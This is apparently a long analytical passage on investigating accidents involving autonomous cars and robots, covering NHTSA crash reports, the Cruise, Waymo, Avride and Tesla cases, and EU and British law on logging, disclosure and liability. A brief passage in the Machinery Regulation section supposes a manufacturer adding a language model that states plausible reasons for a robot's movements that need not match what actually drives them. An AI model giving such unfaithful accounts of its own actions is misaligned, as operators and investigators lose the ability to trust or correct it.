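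Companies may ask NHTSA to keep three fields confidential: the software version, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the narrative. These are probably the most useful fields for explaining a crash. NHTSA limits what companies can withhold by requiring them to mark the exact words in the narrative that they want kept confidential and to justify the request, which it can refuse.

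Platform Aeronaut's *Report 31101-15578* (2026), on a minor crash in Dallas in June 2026, is an example of what a crash narrative can include. At 10:06 p.m., an Avride car in autonomous mode was crossing a parking lot. It stopped completely at a four-way junction and then went straight on, "having established the right of way". An SUV to its left failed to stop and entered the junction. The report gives a speed of 4 mph (6 km/h) and no injuries.

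The public copy of an incident report replaces the day and exact place with "XXX". According to NHTSA's guide to the data, *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* (2025), "XXX" marks details that might identify people. The omitted details do not describe the software, but without the day and place, an outsider would struggle to find a witness or a security camera.

According to the narrative, the crash happened because the SUV did not stop. That explanation would be useful to an insurer, but an engineer would also ask why the Avride car did not wait when the SUV kept coming. The form has no field for when the software detected the SUV, what path it predicted, or when it started to brake. Avride also included a conclusion about traffic law, "Having established the right of way", in what otherwise reads as a description of events.

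### Cruise and the twenty feet after the impact

The best-known failure of crash reporting involved accurate footage. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman who was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car braked, but hit her and stopped on top of her.

The car then moved again because the ADS had wrongly registered the impact as a collision with the side of the car, so it tried to pull over. It dragged the woman about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h). A camera on the car had her legs in view, but the software was not tracking her as a pedestrian. The ADS ended the manoeuvre after detecting abnormal wheel motion. The Nissan's driver fled, and the woman survived with severe injuries.

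Cruise later hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate what it had told the authorities. The lawyers found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met with regulators the next day. Cruise staff planned to rely on the full video instead of describing what happened, and they played or tried to play it at those meetings. Connection problems probably kept some officials from seeing all of it clearly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. The California Department of Motor Vehicles said it had seen footage only up to the first stop, which Cruise disputed. Journalists saw a clip that ended before the car moved again.

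Cruise's written report to NHTSA on 3 October described the first impact and left out the dragging. So did the follow-up report due ten days later. Several authorities then acted against the company:

- On 24 October 2023, the Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because it found that Cruise had misrepresented safety information.
- In June 2024, the California Public Utilities Commission approved a settlement with a penalty of $112,500.
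- In September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million and accept additional reporting duties.
- In November 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation. It paid a $500,000 criminal fine under an agreement that deferred prosecution.

The payments total about $2.1 million, a small sum for a company backed by General Motors. Losing the permits did far more harm. Cruise stopped driving on public roads nationwide and recalled the software in 950 cars, its chief executive resigned, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business at the end of 2024.

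Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with correcting news stories that blamed their car for the first collision. It did not find that they had set out to deceive regulators. Cruise's leaders could truthfully say that the Nissan had put the woman in front of their car, but regulators also needed to know why the car drove on with her underneath it.

Cruise had already worked out what the footage showed but didn't point out the second movement to officials. They could have studied the video themselves, but dark, busy footage is easy to misread without that help. NHTSA's current order gives companies five days to file a first report on such a crash, up from one day under the version then in force. The extra time should help companies gather facts they don't yet have, but Cruise already knew about the second movement it left out.

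### Waymo's explanation for passing school buses

A company can also give a specific and believable explanation of a fault without fixing the whole problem. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta approached a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car first stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, near children getting off. The car hit nothing, so the crash order did not require a report, and NHTSA opened its investigation in October because of a media report.

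By then, school officials in Austin, Texas, had also documented 19 violations and asked Waymo to stop driving while children were travelling to and from school. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, emailed the company to ask whether it had stopped, whether it had a software fix, and whether it would file a recall.

On 3 December, NHTSA sent Waymo twelve requests in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). For each incident, Waymo had to supply the software version and video from at least 30 seconds before the possible violation until 30 seconds after it. It also had to supply a composite view, with the video next to the car's planned path, the paths it predicted for other road users, and everyone's speed, along with "a brief explanation of each Waymo ADS's decision-making". If the videos did not make the behaviour fully interpretable, Waymo had to show what else in perception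 or planning had influenced the decision.

This is a much better question than any on the crash form, because the planned and predicted paths let NHTSA's staff see whether the car predicted the bus's movements incorrectly or predicted them correctly and moved anyway. But Waymo prepares the views itself, and a system trained end to end might have no predicted paths to show. NHTSA also asked for all of Waymo's tests and simulations of the problem, including planned ones, but the letter doesn't require Waymo to run any particular replay.

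A week later Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the software had long included features to keep the cars out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how it predicted the intentions of other road users. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on to clear the way. Waymo knew of 12 related citations and no collisions.

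Waymo's explanation is quite good. It covers why the cars drove on when they should have stayed stopped, and why they started doing so that autumn. It can also be tested, because a car running the older release should stay stopped in a replay of the same encounters. Waymo gave the explanation in the recall form's description of the defect and left the separate box for the cause empty.

Waymo had updated every affected car by 17 November, before it filed the recall. But on 12 January 2026 one of its cars passed another school bus in Austin, for a reason that is not in the recall report. According to NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car stopped for the bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove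 past the extended stop arms. Five cars with human drivers also passed the bus.

The car's software had at least identified the right answer as a possibility. To explain this incident, an investigator needs to know what the remote assistant could see, how long they had to answer, and why the software allowed a single wrong answer to override the stop. NHTSA had already asked Waymo in December for video of any remote assistance, and that now looks like one of its more useful requests.

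In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the school bus incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report. NHTSA will assess the fix and look for the causes of the later incidents. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

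Although most of the incidents came after the fix, that doesn't prove the fix failed. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before the fix, and roughly nine months of school have followed it. Even if the monthly number of incidents had fallen by three quarters, those nine months would have produced 9 × 0.25 = 2.25 times the old monthly number, compared with 2 times in the two months before. But the later incidents do mean that Waymo's December explanation, even if entirely correct, does not cover every way its cars can pass a school bus.

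### Avride's recall

NHTSA's investigation of Avride began with crash reports. The agency opened it on 6 May 2026 after 16 crashes, mostly in Dallas, all with a safety monitor in the driver's seat, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*. Avride's recall report refers to 21 incidents. The cars had changed lanes into other vehicles, failed to slow for stopped ones, and hit objects that partly blocked the lane. One person had a minor injury. NHTSA suggested that the cars might be too assertive and not competent enough. Avride replied that its incidents per mile had steadily fallen, but the crash reports cannot be used to check this because they don't include mileage.

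In August Avride recalled the software in 223 vehicles. Avride's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026) attributes the condition to "scenario-dependent constraints" in which the system may carry out inaccurate sideways manoeuvres "with high confidence". This explains very little, because it restates that the cars steered wrongly in some situations without identifying the situations, the component or the change that caused it. Nobody could design a replay to test this explanation, whereas Waymo's account comes close to specifying one.

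The recall covers software before version RC-01-05, and Avride planned to update every car by 31 August. Avride's June filing about a collision with a passenger car in clear weather lists the software version as RC-03-27. An outsider can't tell from the two labels which version came first, or therefore whether the car in that crash had the recalled fault.

NHTSA's reply, *ADS Software May Cause Unexpected Vehicle Movement* (2026), acknowledges the recall and asks Avride to check the details. An acknowledgement doesn't mean that NHTSA's engineers have tested the new software or accepted the stated cause. The school bus case shows that the agency may not judge the remedy until more incidents have occurred.

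### Logging, reporting and explanation in the EU's AI Act

Three articles of the EU's AI Act appear to cover accidents. They apply to "high-risk" systems, which include some AI in products that already need outside safety checks and AI for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing.

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to record events automatically over its lifetime, so that people can identify risky situations and monitor how the system works. Companies must generally keep the logs for at least six months. Unlike the vehicle recorder rules, Article 12 does not specify which signals to record or how often to sample them.

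Under Article 73, the company that supplies a high-risk system must report serious incidents to the national authority within 15 days of learning of them, or 10 days if someone has died. It can send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, and it must inform the authority before altering the system in a way that could affect a later search for the cause. That last rule would be valuable in the kitchen case, where the maker might otherwise release an update that overwrites the software that moved the pan. However, the reporting duty covers death and serious harm to health, and a second-degree burn on a forearm may not count as serious.

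Article 86 is the only one that gives an explanation to the person affected. It entitles them to a clear and meaningful account of the AI system's role in a decision and the main elements of the decision. For the burned guest to use it, all of the following would have to be true:

1. The system appears in Annex III, outside the entry on critical infrastructure. Home robots and cars do not.
2. A deployer, meaning a person or organisation using the system, took a decision based on its output. Nobody took a decision based on the arm's swing, and the Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal purposes, such as the robot's owner.
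3. The decision had legal effects or affected the guest to a similar degree, in a way the guest considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. A burn might well pass this test, but the first two have already failed.

So Article 86 almost never applies directly to a physical injury, but it might apply to a decision that led to one. Annex III includes systems that allocate tasks to workers based on their behaviour or personal traits. If a warehouse used such a system to send a tired worker into an area full of moving robots, and a robot hit the worker, the worker could ask the employer to explain the assignment. The worker could not use Article 86 to find out why the robot failed to stop. The article could also apply later, if a public authority used AI to decide the worker's claim for disability benefits.

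The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, moved the start of these duties to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It also changed how the duties apply to products. Vehicles were always largely outside the Act, but the European Commission must take the Act's technical requirements into account when writing vehicle rules. Under the deal the European Parliament and member states reached in May 2026, machinery gets similar treatment, and the Commission can add AI requirements through the Machinery Regulation.

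| | Road vehicles | Machinery | Annex III systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 12, logging | Only through future vehicle rules | Only through future machinery rules | From 2 December 2027 |
| Article 73, incident reports | No | Not directly | From 2 December 2027 |
| Article 86, explanation | No | No | From 2 December 2027, except critical infrastructure |
| Main duties elsewhere | Vehicle approval rules, including UN Regulation 185 once in force | Machinery Regulation, from 20 January 2027 | Depends on the use |

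The kitchen robot might not fit neatly into any one of these columns. If its maker treats it as radio equipment to avoid the Machinery Regulation, the AI Act could apply instead, because it can apply directly to radio equipment. Articles 12 and 73 of that Act would then apply from August 2028 if the robot's AI performs a safety function and the robot needs an outside safety assessment.

### Telling the operator what a machine will do and why

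Section 1.1.6 of Annex III to the Machinery Regulation is the closest thing in EU law to a requirement that robots explain their movements. Where relevant, the maker must design a self-evolving, autonomous machine to communicate to operators, in a way they can understand, what it is going to do and why.

The section covers ergonomics and is generally meant to reduce operators' discomfort, fatigue and stress, which largely explains the duty's limits. The duty concerns planned actions, so it does not require an explanation after an accident. It also doesn't require the machine to store what it told the operator. It protects operators, meaning people who install, use, clean, repair or move the machine. The guest was not an operator because they were only standing nearby, in what the regulation calls a danger zone.

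The kitchen robot would probably have satisfied the duty by announcing, "I am moving the pan to the worktop because you asked me to." That statement would have been true, but it would not have warned the guest about a swing to the left that the controller selected only a fraction of a second before the arm moved. A stricter reading would require the robot to announce each change of direction, but nobody could follow those announcements at half a metre per second. A light or sound that indicates where the arm is about to go would help a bystander more, though it would not explain why the arm is moving.

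The regulation does not require the stated reason to be faithful either. A manufacturer could add a language model that writes plausible reasons and never test whether those reasons affect the movement. National authorities might object that a false reason is not comprehensible communication, but they would have to infer that, because the text does not say it.

The regulation also requires manufacturers to inform the national authorities immediately if they have reason to believe their machine presents a risk, and to describe the problem and any corrective measures. This duty is likely to matter more than anything in the AI Act when an industrial robot injures someone.

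### Reports from vehicles in service, and the British Act

UN Regulation 185, which cannot enter into force before 30 January 2027, requires manufacturers to monitor their automated driving systems in use after approval. They must report to the approval authority soon after serious occurrences and also at regular intervals. The UN guidelines behind the regulation list crashes and many other occurrences, such as driving outside the conditions the system was designed for or failing to reach a safe stop. The authority can compare these reports with the safety claims the manufacturer made to get approval. With similar reporting, a regulator might have learned about the school buses from Waymo instead of the news.

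In Great Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 gives the government some of the strongest powers over what companies disclose. Most of these powers depend on further regulations, and the government has aimed to have the full scheme working in the second half of 2027. Every authorised vehicle will have a company responsible for how it drives, and a vehicle with nobody in charge on board will also have a licensed operator. The government can require both the company and the operator to collect and share information. It can also demand documents and answers by formal notice, and fine companies that do not comply.

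The Act also makes it a crime for these companies to give the government false or misleading safety information, or to withhold required information. A more serious offence applies if the false or missing information relates to a danger that then kills or seriously injures someone. Senior managers can be personally liable in some circumstances. Cruise's report would test such a law, because a document can mislead even if every statement in it is true. A company can defend itself by proving that it took all reasonable precautions, which gives it a reason to have someone who knows all the facts check the report before submitting it.

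The British Act also lets the government appoint inspectors to investigate incidents involving automated vehicles. They can enter premises, examine vehicles and require people to provide information. As in aviation, their purpose is to reduce future risk, not to establish blame or liability. The Act therefore gives the state strong powers to find out why a car hit someone, but a person seeking compensation still has to prove a case or settle with an insurer.

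## How courts decide when the machine is hard to explain

An injured person can usually sue for negligence or under product liability law, and prosecutors can sometimes bring a criminal case. The details differ between countries, but the basic elements are similar. In each proceeding, someone must prove what caused the injury. The reasons for the machine's behavior need not be proved separately, but they may be the best evidence of the cause.

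| | What the claimant or prosecutor must prove | Where the machine's reasons matter |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | A person or company owed a duty of care, fell short of it, and so caused the injury | Showing that more careful work would have prevented the injury |
| Product liability | The product had a defect, and the defect caused the damage | Identifying the defect, unless the behaviour alone reveals it |
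| Criminal law | A person committed the offence with the required state of mind, such as recklessness, beyond reasonable doubt | Showing what danger that person knew about or ignored |

Negligence is usually the hardest claim to prove against the maker of an opaque machine. The guest with the burned arm would have to show that people at the company made a mistake. If the guest's lawyer argues that the company should have tested version 4.2 with someone standing near the machine's arm, the lawyer must also show that the test would have revealed the problem. That is difficult without knowing roughly why the arm swung.

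Under strict product liability, the maker of a defective robot may have to pay for the harm it causes, even if the maker was careful. A guest burned by a home robot would still have to prove a defect, but a court could find the robot unsafe because it pours hot oil on a bystander, regardless of what its network computed.

A machine has no state of mind, so prosecutors in a criminal case have to show what a person knew. Footage of the Tempe operator looking down is more relevant to her guilt than the software's changing classifications are. An executive on trial over a robot might argue that its behaviour was unforeseeable because nobody can explain it. A prosecutor could reply that selling such a machine was itself reckless. Much would depend on whether the executive knew about failed tests or near misses.

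### The new EU directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and the old rules still apply to products placed on the market before that date. The directive counts software as a product, so the company that trained a kitchen robot's neural network could be liable alongside the robot's maker. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

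Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and they generally can't make its protections stronger or weaker. Germany's cabinet approved a bill in December 2025. Governments often miss such deadlines, and when one does, an injured person in that country generally can't enforce the directive against a private company. Judges there must still interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can.

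In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people who sue for negligence. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year. Someone who sues a delivery company for using a robot carelessly therefore still depends on national rules of proof.

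### Getting the evidence

Under Article 9 of the product liability directive, a court must order the defendant to disclose the relevant evidence it has once the claimant has presented enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. Showing that a claim is plausible is much easier than proving it, and the guest could probably do so with medical records, a phone video and the owner's account.

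According to the directive's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, this can include new documents that the defendant creates by compiling or classifying existing evidence. A timeline drawn from several logs would qualify, but new replays probably would not, so the guest's expert would need access to the archived software to run them.

Judges can order disclosure only if it is necessary and proportionate, and they must consider trade secrets. A robot maker will probably fight hard to keep its model weights private, but secrecy doesn't automatically justify refusing disclosure. A judge can restrict who sees a document, limit who attends a hearing, or release only a redacted version. For a learned controller, it would make sense to let the guest's expert run replays on the maker's computers without copying the weights.

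The judge can also make a party present its evidence in an easily accessible and understandable way, if the cost and effort are proportionate. This is the closest thing in the directive to a right to an explanation. For example, the maker might have to turn thousands of motor readings into a labelled graph. But a clear graph can mislead, and the directive contains no test of whether an explanation is faithful. Since the maker has an interest in the outcome, the guest's expert should get the raw data too.

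Under Article 9 either side can ask for evidence, so the maker can request the guest's phone video if it shows that it needs the video for its defence. But the article can't help if the robot never recorded the data, and it covers only the parties to the case. National law governs disclosure by anyone else, so if the network's supplier holds the test results, the guest's lawyer may have to sue the supplier as well to be sure of getting them.

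### When a court presumes a defect or a cause

The claimant normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. Article 10 sets out five situations in which a court must presume part of this. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions, but the directive doesn't specify how, so the last column gives examples of possible rebuttals.

| Condition | What the court presumes | How a robot maker might rebut it |
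|---|---|---|
| The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence | Defect | Produce the evidence and show that the robot was safe |
| The claimant shows that the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | Defect | Show that the robot was just as safe by other means |
| The claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage in foreseeable use or ordinary circumstances | Defect | Show that the movement was a reasonable response to a greater danger |
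| The product has a defect, and the damage is of a kind typical of that defect | Causal link | Show that something else caused the injury |
| Despite disclosure, the claimant faces excessive difficulty in proving the case, and shows that a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causal link or both | Use replays or tests to show that there was no defect or no link |

A recital gives the example of a product that breaks a safety rule because it lacks the logging equipment the law requires. Under this reading, a missing recorder helps the claimant even though a recorder would not have prevented the accident. Recording duties like those in the Machinery Regulation would then matter in court as well as to regulators. A maker could argue that a logging rule isn't meant to prevent burns, but courts will probably follow such a specific recital.

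The presumption for excessively difficult cases matters most for controllers trained with machine learning. When deciding whether a case qualifies, judges should consider whether the product uses machine learning and whether the claimant would have to explain how an AI system works internally. The claimant has to argue that the case is too difficult to prove, but doesn't have to prove the difficulty or explain which features of the system cause it.

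The claimant has to show that the defect or the causal link is likely. The European Union put no number on "likely", but the recitals contrast it with the high degree of probability that national courts often demand. A probability of necessity calculated from replays could be good evidence here, provided the expert states the assumptions.

Judges must consider recalls when they assess safety, but a recall does not by itself create a presumption of defect. A later improvement does not prove a defect either, so the guest could not win just by showing that version 4.3 works better than version 4.2.

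### The maker's defences

Article 11 lists facts that a company can prove to avoid liability. One is that the defect probably did not exist when the company put the product on the market. This defence fails if the defect comes from software, an update, a missing safety update or a connected digital service under the maker's control. For example, if the maker's software update made a kitchen robot dangerous, the maker can't avoid liability by proving that the robot was safe when it left the factory.

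A company can also defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, not what the company's own engineers knew. This standard applies for as long as the company controls the product, so a company that can still send updates has to keep up with new research. Member states can exclude this defence in some circumstances.

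A company can discover a defect in a learned controller without being able to explain it, which weakens this defence for makers who argue that nobody fully understands their networks. A few dozen trials with a dummy beside the pan might have shown that the arm sometimes swings towards people, and the maker could then have held back the update.

Other defences protect companies whose product is defective because it obeys the law, and suppliers whose component failed because of the product's overall design or the maker's instructions. The injured person's negligence can reduce the compensation, but a third party's cannot. The owner's failure to pass on the one-metre warning would therefore not reduce what the maker owes the guest. The warning would not by itself protect the maker from liability, because under the recitals a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe.

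### A delivery robot collision with three sets of logs

Suppose in 2028 a delivery robot is driving along a wide pavement in daylight at 6 km/h. It turns towards a woman standing at a bus stop, knocks her over and breaks her wrist. A shop's security camera records the collision. She sues the robot's maker in an EU country that has implemented the directive.

In the **full logs** case, the maker discloses the images, the list of detected objects, the planned paths and the archived software. The logs show that the robot detected the woman four seconds before impact, from 6.7 metres away, but predicted that she would board a bus. Her expert replays the same inputs with the previous software version, and in the replay the robot drives around her. She can therefore prove the defect and the causal link without any presumption. On different facts, the same kinds of records could clear the maker,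 for example by showing that an independent repair shop had wired the steering motor backwards.

**Withheld logs.** The shop's video and the woman's medical records make her claim plausible, so the court orders disclosure, but the maker hands over only a speed log. The court must then presume that the robot was defective. It can probably also presume that the defect caused her injuries, because broken bones are typical of a robot that fails to avoid pedestrians. This second step is slightly awkward, because the judge has to decide what damage is typical of a defect that nobody has identified. A sensible judge would use the defect she alleges.

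The maker can still rebut the presumption by producing the logs, which the rule encourages. But if the robot has overwritten them, the maker has no logs to withhold, so the claimant would need to show that the maker broke a logging rule, use another presumption, or rely on national rules about destroyed evidence.

**The logs are complete, but experts cannot interpret them.** This robot has a single network that turns camera images into steering commands. The maker discloses everything, and experts for both sides agree that the hardware worked and that the network commanded the turn, but they can't work out why it did. Removing the bus shelter from the images stops the turn in some replays, but so does changing the colour of the pavement.

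She could argue that driving into a person standing still is an obvious malfunction, which she can show without explaining the network. Or she could argue that proof is excessively difficult and that a defect is likely, because the robot hits her in 160 of 200 replays while a competitor's robot stops. The maker then has to disprove a defect in a network that it can't explain either. It might cite a million safe encounters with pedestrians, but a good average doesn't show that this turn was safe. Compared with the ordinary burden of proof, this shifts most of the disadvantage of the network's opacity from her to the maker.

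She has a good chance of compensation in all three versions, but she finds out why the robot hit her only when the maker discloses logs that experts can interpret.

### Benavides v. Tesla

The best-documented American case arose from a crash on Card Sound Road in Key Largo, Florida, on the evening of 25 April 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S using Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 driver assistance. Autopilot's cruise control was capped at 45 mph on that road, but McGee was pressing the accelerator and going 62 mph (100 km/h). He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

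According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), the car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but gave no warning of them and did not brake. Autopilot shut off about 1.65 seconds before the collision, and the car displayed a visual alert but no reason for the shutoff. The parties disagreed about whether McGee's foot on the accelerator had disabled automatic emergency braking.

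#### The missing snapshot

Much of the best evidence was in a "snapshot", a package of data that the car compiles after a crash. Engineers can turn it into a video of what the car detected and the path it planned. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that the car uploaded the snapshot to Tesla almost immediately and then marked its own copy for deletion, as Teslas routinely did. About two months later, a police investigator took the car's computers to a Tesla service centre. He testified that the technician who downloaded the data told him it was corrupted.

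The plaintiffs began asking Tesla for the crash data in May 2023. Tesla produced video from the front camera and some logs, but said it could not find a snapshot. In 2024 the plaintiffs got the computers from the Florida Highway Patrol. Tesla proposed switching on the Autopilot computer, but a hacker advising the plaintiffs objected because this could trigger an update and overwrite evidence. He worked from a forensic copy instead, and within minutes found the data and confirmation that Tesla had received it. Tesla then admitted that the snapshot had been on its servers all along.

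The plaintiffs asked Judge Beth Bloom to rule against Tesla outright or at least to treat the defect as established. She refused both requests in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025). Such severe penalties require bad faith and harm to the other side's case. According to Thadani and Siddiqui, a Tesla engineer had testified that someone at the company probably deleted its central copy of the data. But Bloom was not persuaded that Tesla had deliberately withheld the data or tried to destroy it. She called the failure negligent and noted that the plaintiffs had all the data three months before trial. Tesla had to pay the costs its failure caused them.

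While the snapshot was missing, an EU court could have presumed a defect because Tesla had failed to disclose relevant evidence, without having to find bad faith. This presumption is milder than what the plaintiffs wanted in Miami, because Tesla could have rebutted it. It is less clear whether the presumption would still have applied once the plaintiffs had recovered the data themselves.

Bad faith is hard but not impossible to prove. In a separate Florida case, a judge found in October 2025 that Tesla had wilfully or deliberately disregarded two disclosure orders from 2023, according to CleanTechnica (2025). Tesla had handed over 123,000 pages of testing documents that July.

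#### The trial

Both sides used the recovered snapshot. In the video made from it, the car detects a vehicle from about 170 feet (52 metres) away and a pedestrian from about 116 feet (35 metres), and plans a path straight through the parked Tahoe. Tesla's lawyer argued that McGee would have had plenty of time to react if he had been watching the road, while the plaintiffs' lawyer argued that the car had failed to warn him that the road was ending.

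At 62 mph a car covers 91 feet a second, so those detections came about 1.9 and 1.3 seconds before impact. Hard braking at 8 m/s² would have stopped the car in about 48 metres (157 feet), leaving almost no margin even if it had braked as soon as it detected the vehicle. A warning at that moment would have given McGee very little time to look up and brake. The plaintiffs had a better argument about timing based on the radar log, which they contended showed that the radar detected the Tahoe from more than 350 feet away, almost four seconds before impact.

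The jury did not have to decide what Autopilot's software had computed, because the plaintiffs mostly challenged design choices that anyone could understand. They argued that Tesla should have prevented drivers from using Autopilot on a road like this, monitored drivers better, made the car brake for obstacles outside its lane, and given adequate warnings. In three months McGee had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattention, and he often got Autopilot back by briefly parking the car. Tesla recorded this misuse but did not significantly restrict him.

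Florida has two tests for a design defect, which Tesla (2025) set out in its motion to overturn the verdict. The consumer-expectation test is whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. The risk-utility test is whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. A claimant can meet the first test without explaining the machine. For the second, someone has to show what a different design would have done, which is the kind of counterfactual question that replays are meant to answer.

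Tesla argued that no car in 2019 could have prevented this crash, and that McGee alone had caused it. Before the trial, Bloom had rejected the idea that McGee's admitted carelessness automatically made him solely responsible, as Stempel (2025) reported for Reuters. She found enough evidence for a jury to decide that defects in Autopilot were a "substantial factor" in the injuries, but she dismissed the claim that Tesla had built this particular car incorrectly.

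On 1 August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible and McGee 67 per cent. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs and was not a defendant. Jurors valued Angulo's losses at $70 million, so Tesla's share was $23.1 million. Tesla's share of the damages for Benavides Leon's estate was $19.5 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million.

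The dispute over the snapshot may have affected that total. According to Tesla's motion, Bloom ruled that how Tesla handled the data was irrelevant to punitive damages, but let the plaintiffs' lawyers argue that it showed "consciousness of guilt" about the alleged defects. The motion also quotes Mary Cummings, an expert for the plaintiffs, telling the press that the jury understood the punitive damages to be for a cover-up. Tesla has an obvious interest in this account, but it is plausible that jurors punished the company partly for the missing data. If so, losing track of a file that its own lawyer called "amazingly helpful" cost Tesla a lot of money.

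#### The appeal

Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending. The Chamber, a business group, filed a brief in July urging the court to throw out the verdict.

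Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of all three states want the court to reverse the judgment or order a new trial. Failing that, they want it to limit punitive damages to three times compensatory damages. The limit would be about $128 million if the court counts only Tesla's share of the compensatory damages, as Tesla argues it should.

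The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) stresses that the jury held McGee primarily responsible. But his larger share of fault does not make Tesla blameless, and the compensatory damages already account for it through the finding that Tesla was 33 per cent at fault. Tesla's stronger argument is that Florida allows punitive damages only for conduct about as bad as manslaughter. An appeals court could accept that argument and still agree that Autopilot was defective.

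### What legal scholars want explanations to do

Henry Fraser, Rhyle Simcock and Aaron Snoswell examined how opacity obstructs lawsuits like this in *AI Opacity and Explainability in Tort Litigation* (2022). Tort law covers negligence and most other civil claims for injury. They argue that an explanation is useful in court only if it helps prove something the claimant is legally required to prove. They compare techniques for explaining AI with the elements of negligence, product liability and misleading conduct, and consider how disclosure and expert evidence could help.

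In an Australian case, a court found that Trivago, a website that compares hotel prices, had misled consumers by giving the impression that its top offers were the cheapest. Expert evidence about Trivago's algorithm helped show that payments from booking sites had a large effect on the ranking, and that higher-priced offers were placed above cheaper ones in about two-thirds of listings.

The Trivago case is encouraging, but its central question was easier than the one in a robot accident. The experts had to describe how the algorithm generally treated many hotels. For the kitchen burn, an expert also has to establish why one arm moved left on one evening. General evidence about the network could help show a design defect, but it might not prove that the defect caused the burn. A heat map of the last camera image concerns only that evening, so it doesn't show whether the design was reasonable.

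In *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017), Finale Doshi-Velez, Mason Kortz and colleagues found that the law usually requires an explanation of a decision only if the decision affected someone else, there is some benefit in knowing whether it was wrong, and there is reason to suspect an error. The kitchen burn meets all three conditions. The maker would not have to explain each of thirty uneventful trips with a pan, because they give no reason to suspect an error.

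Their definition of an explanation is also fairly modest. An explanation should identify the main factors in a decision, show whether changing a particular factor would have changed the outcome, or show why two similar cases turned out differently. Investigators can use replays to answer many of these questions without tracing every calculation in a network. But the definition fits loan applications somewhat better than robots, because camera images don't come divided into factors.

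Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues treat explanation as one of several ways to hold AI systems accountable, alongside statistical evidence, which can reveal a pattern of harm, and mathematical guarantees, which can rule out certain behaviour in advance. They also warn that explanations cost money and can discourage useful products. A regulator might reasonably accept a proof that a robot's safety monitor always stops its arm within a certain distance, without asking the maker to explain every movement its neural network proposes.

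### Does strict liability make explanation unnecessary?

For small claims, there is a strong argument against spending money to find out why a robot hurt someone if the maker has to pay even when it was careful and courts can presume the defect. Spending €50,000 on experts to settle a €5,000 burn claim would be absurd. Great Britain already separates payment from much of the dispute over fault. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer compensates the victim and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible.

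Even under strict product liability, a maker is liable for an injury only if a defect is proved or presumed, and it has a right to rebut the presumption. If a delivery robot hit a woman because a repair shop made a mistake, the maker needs a faithful explanation of the robot's behavior to prove it. Without one, companies that sell safe machines would sometimes pay for accidents they did not cause, and would probably pass the cost on to customers.

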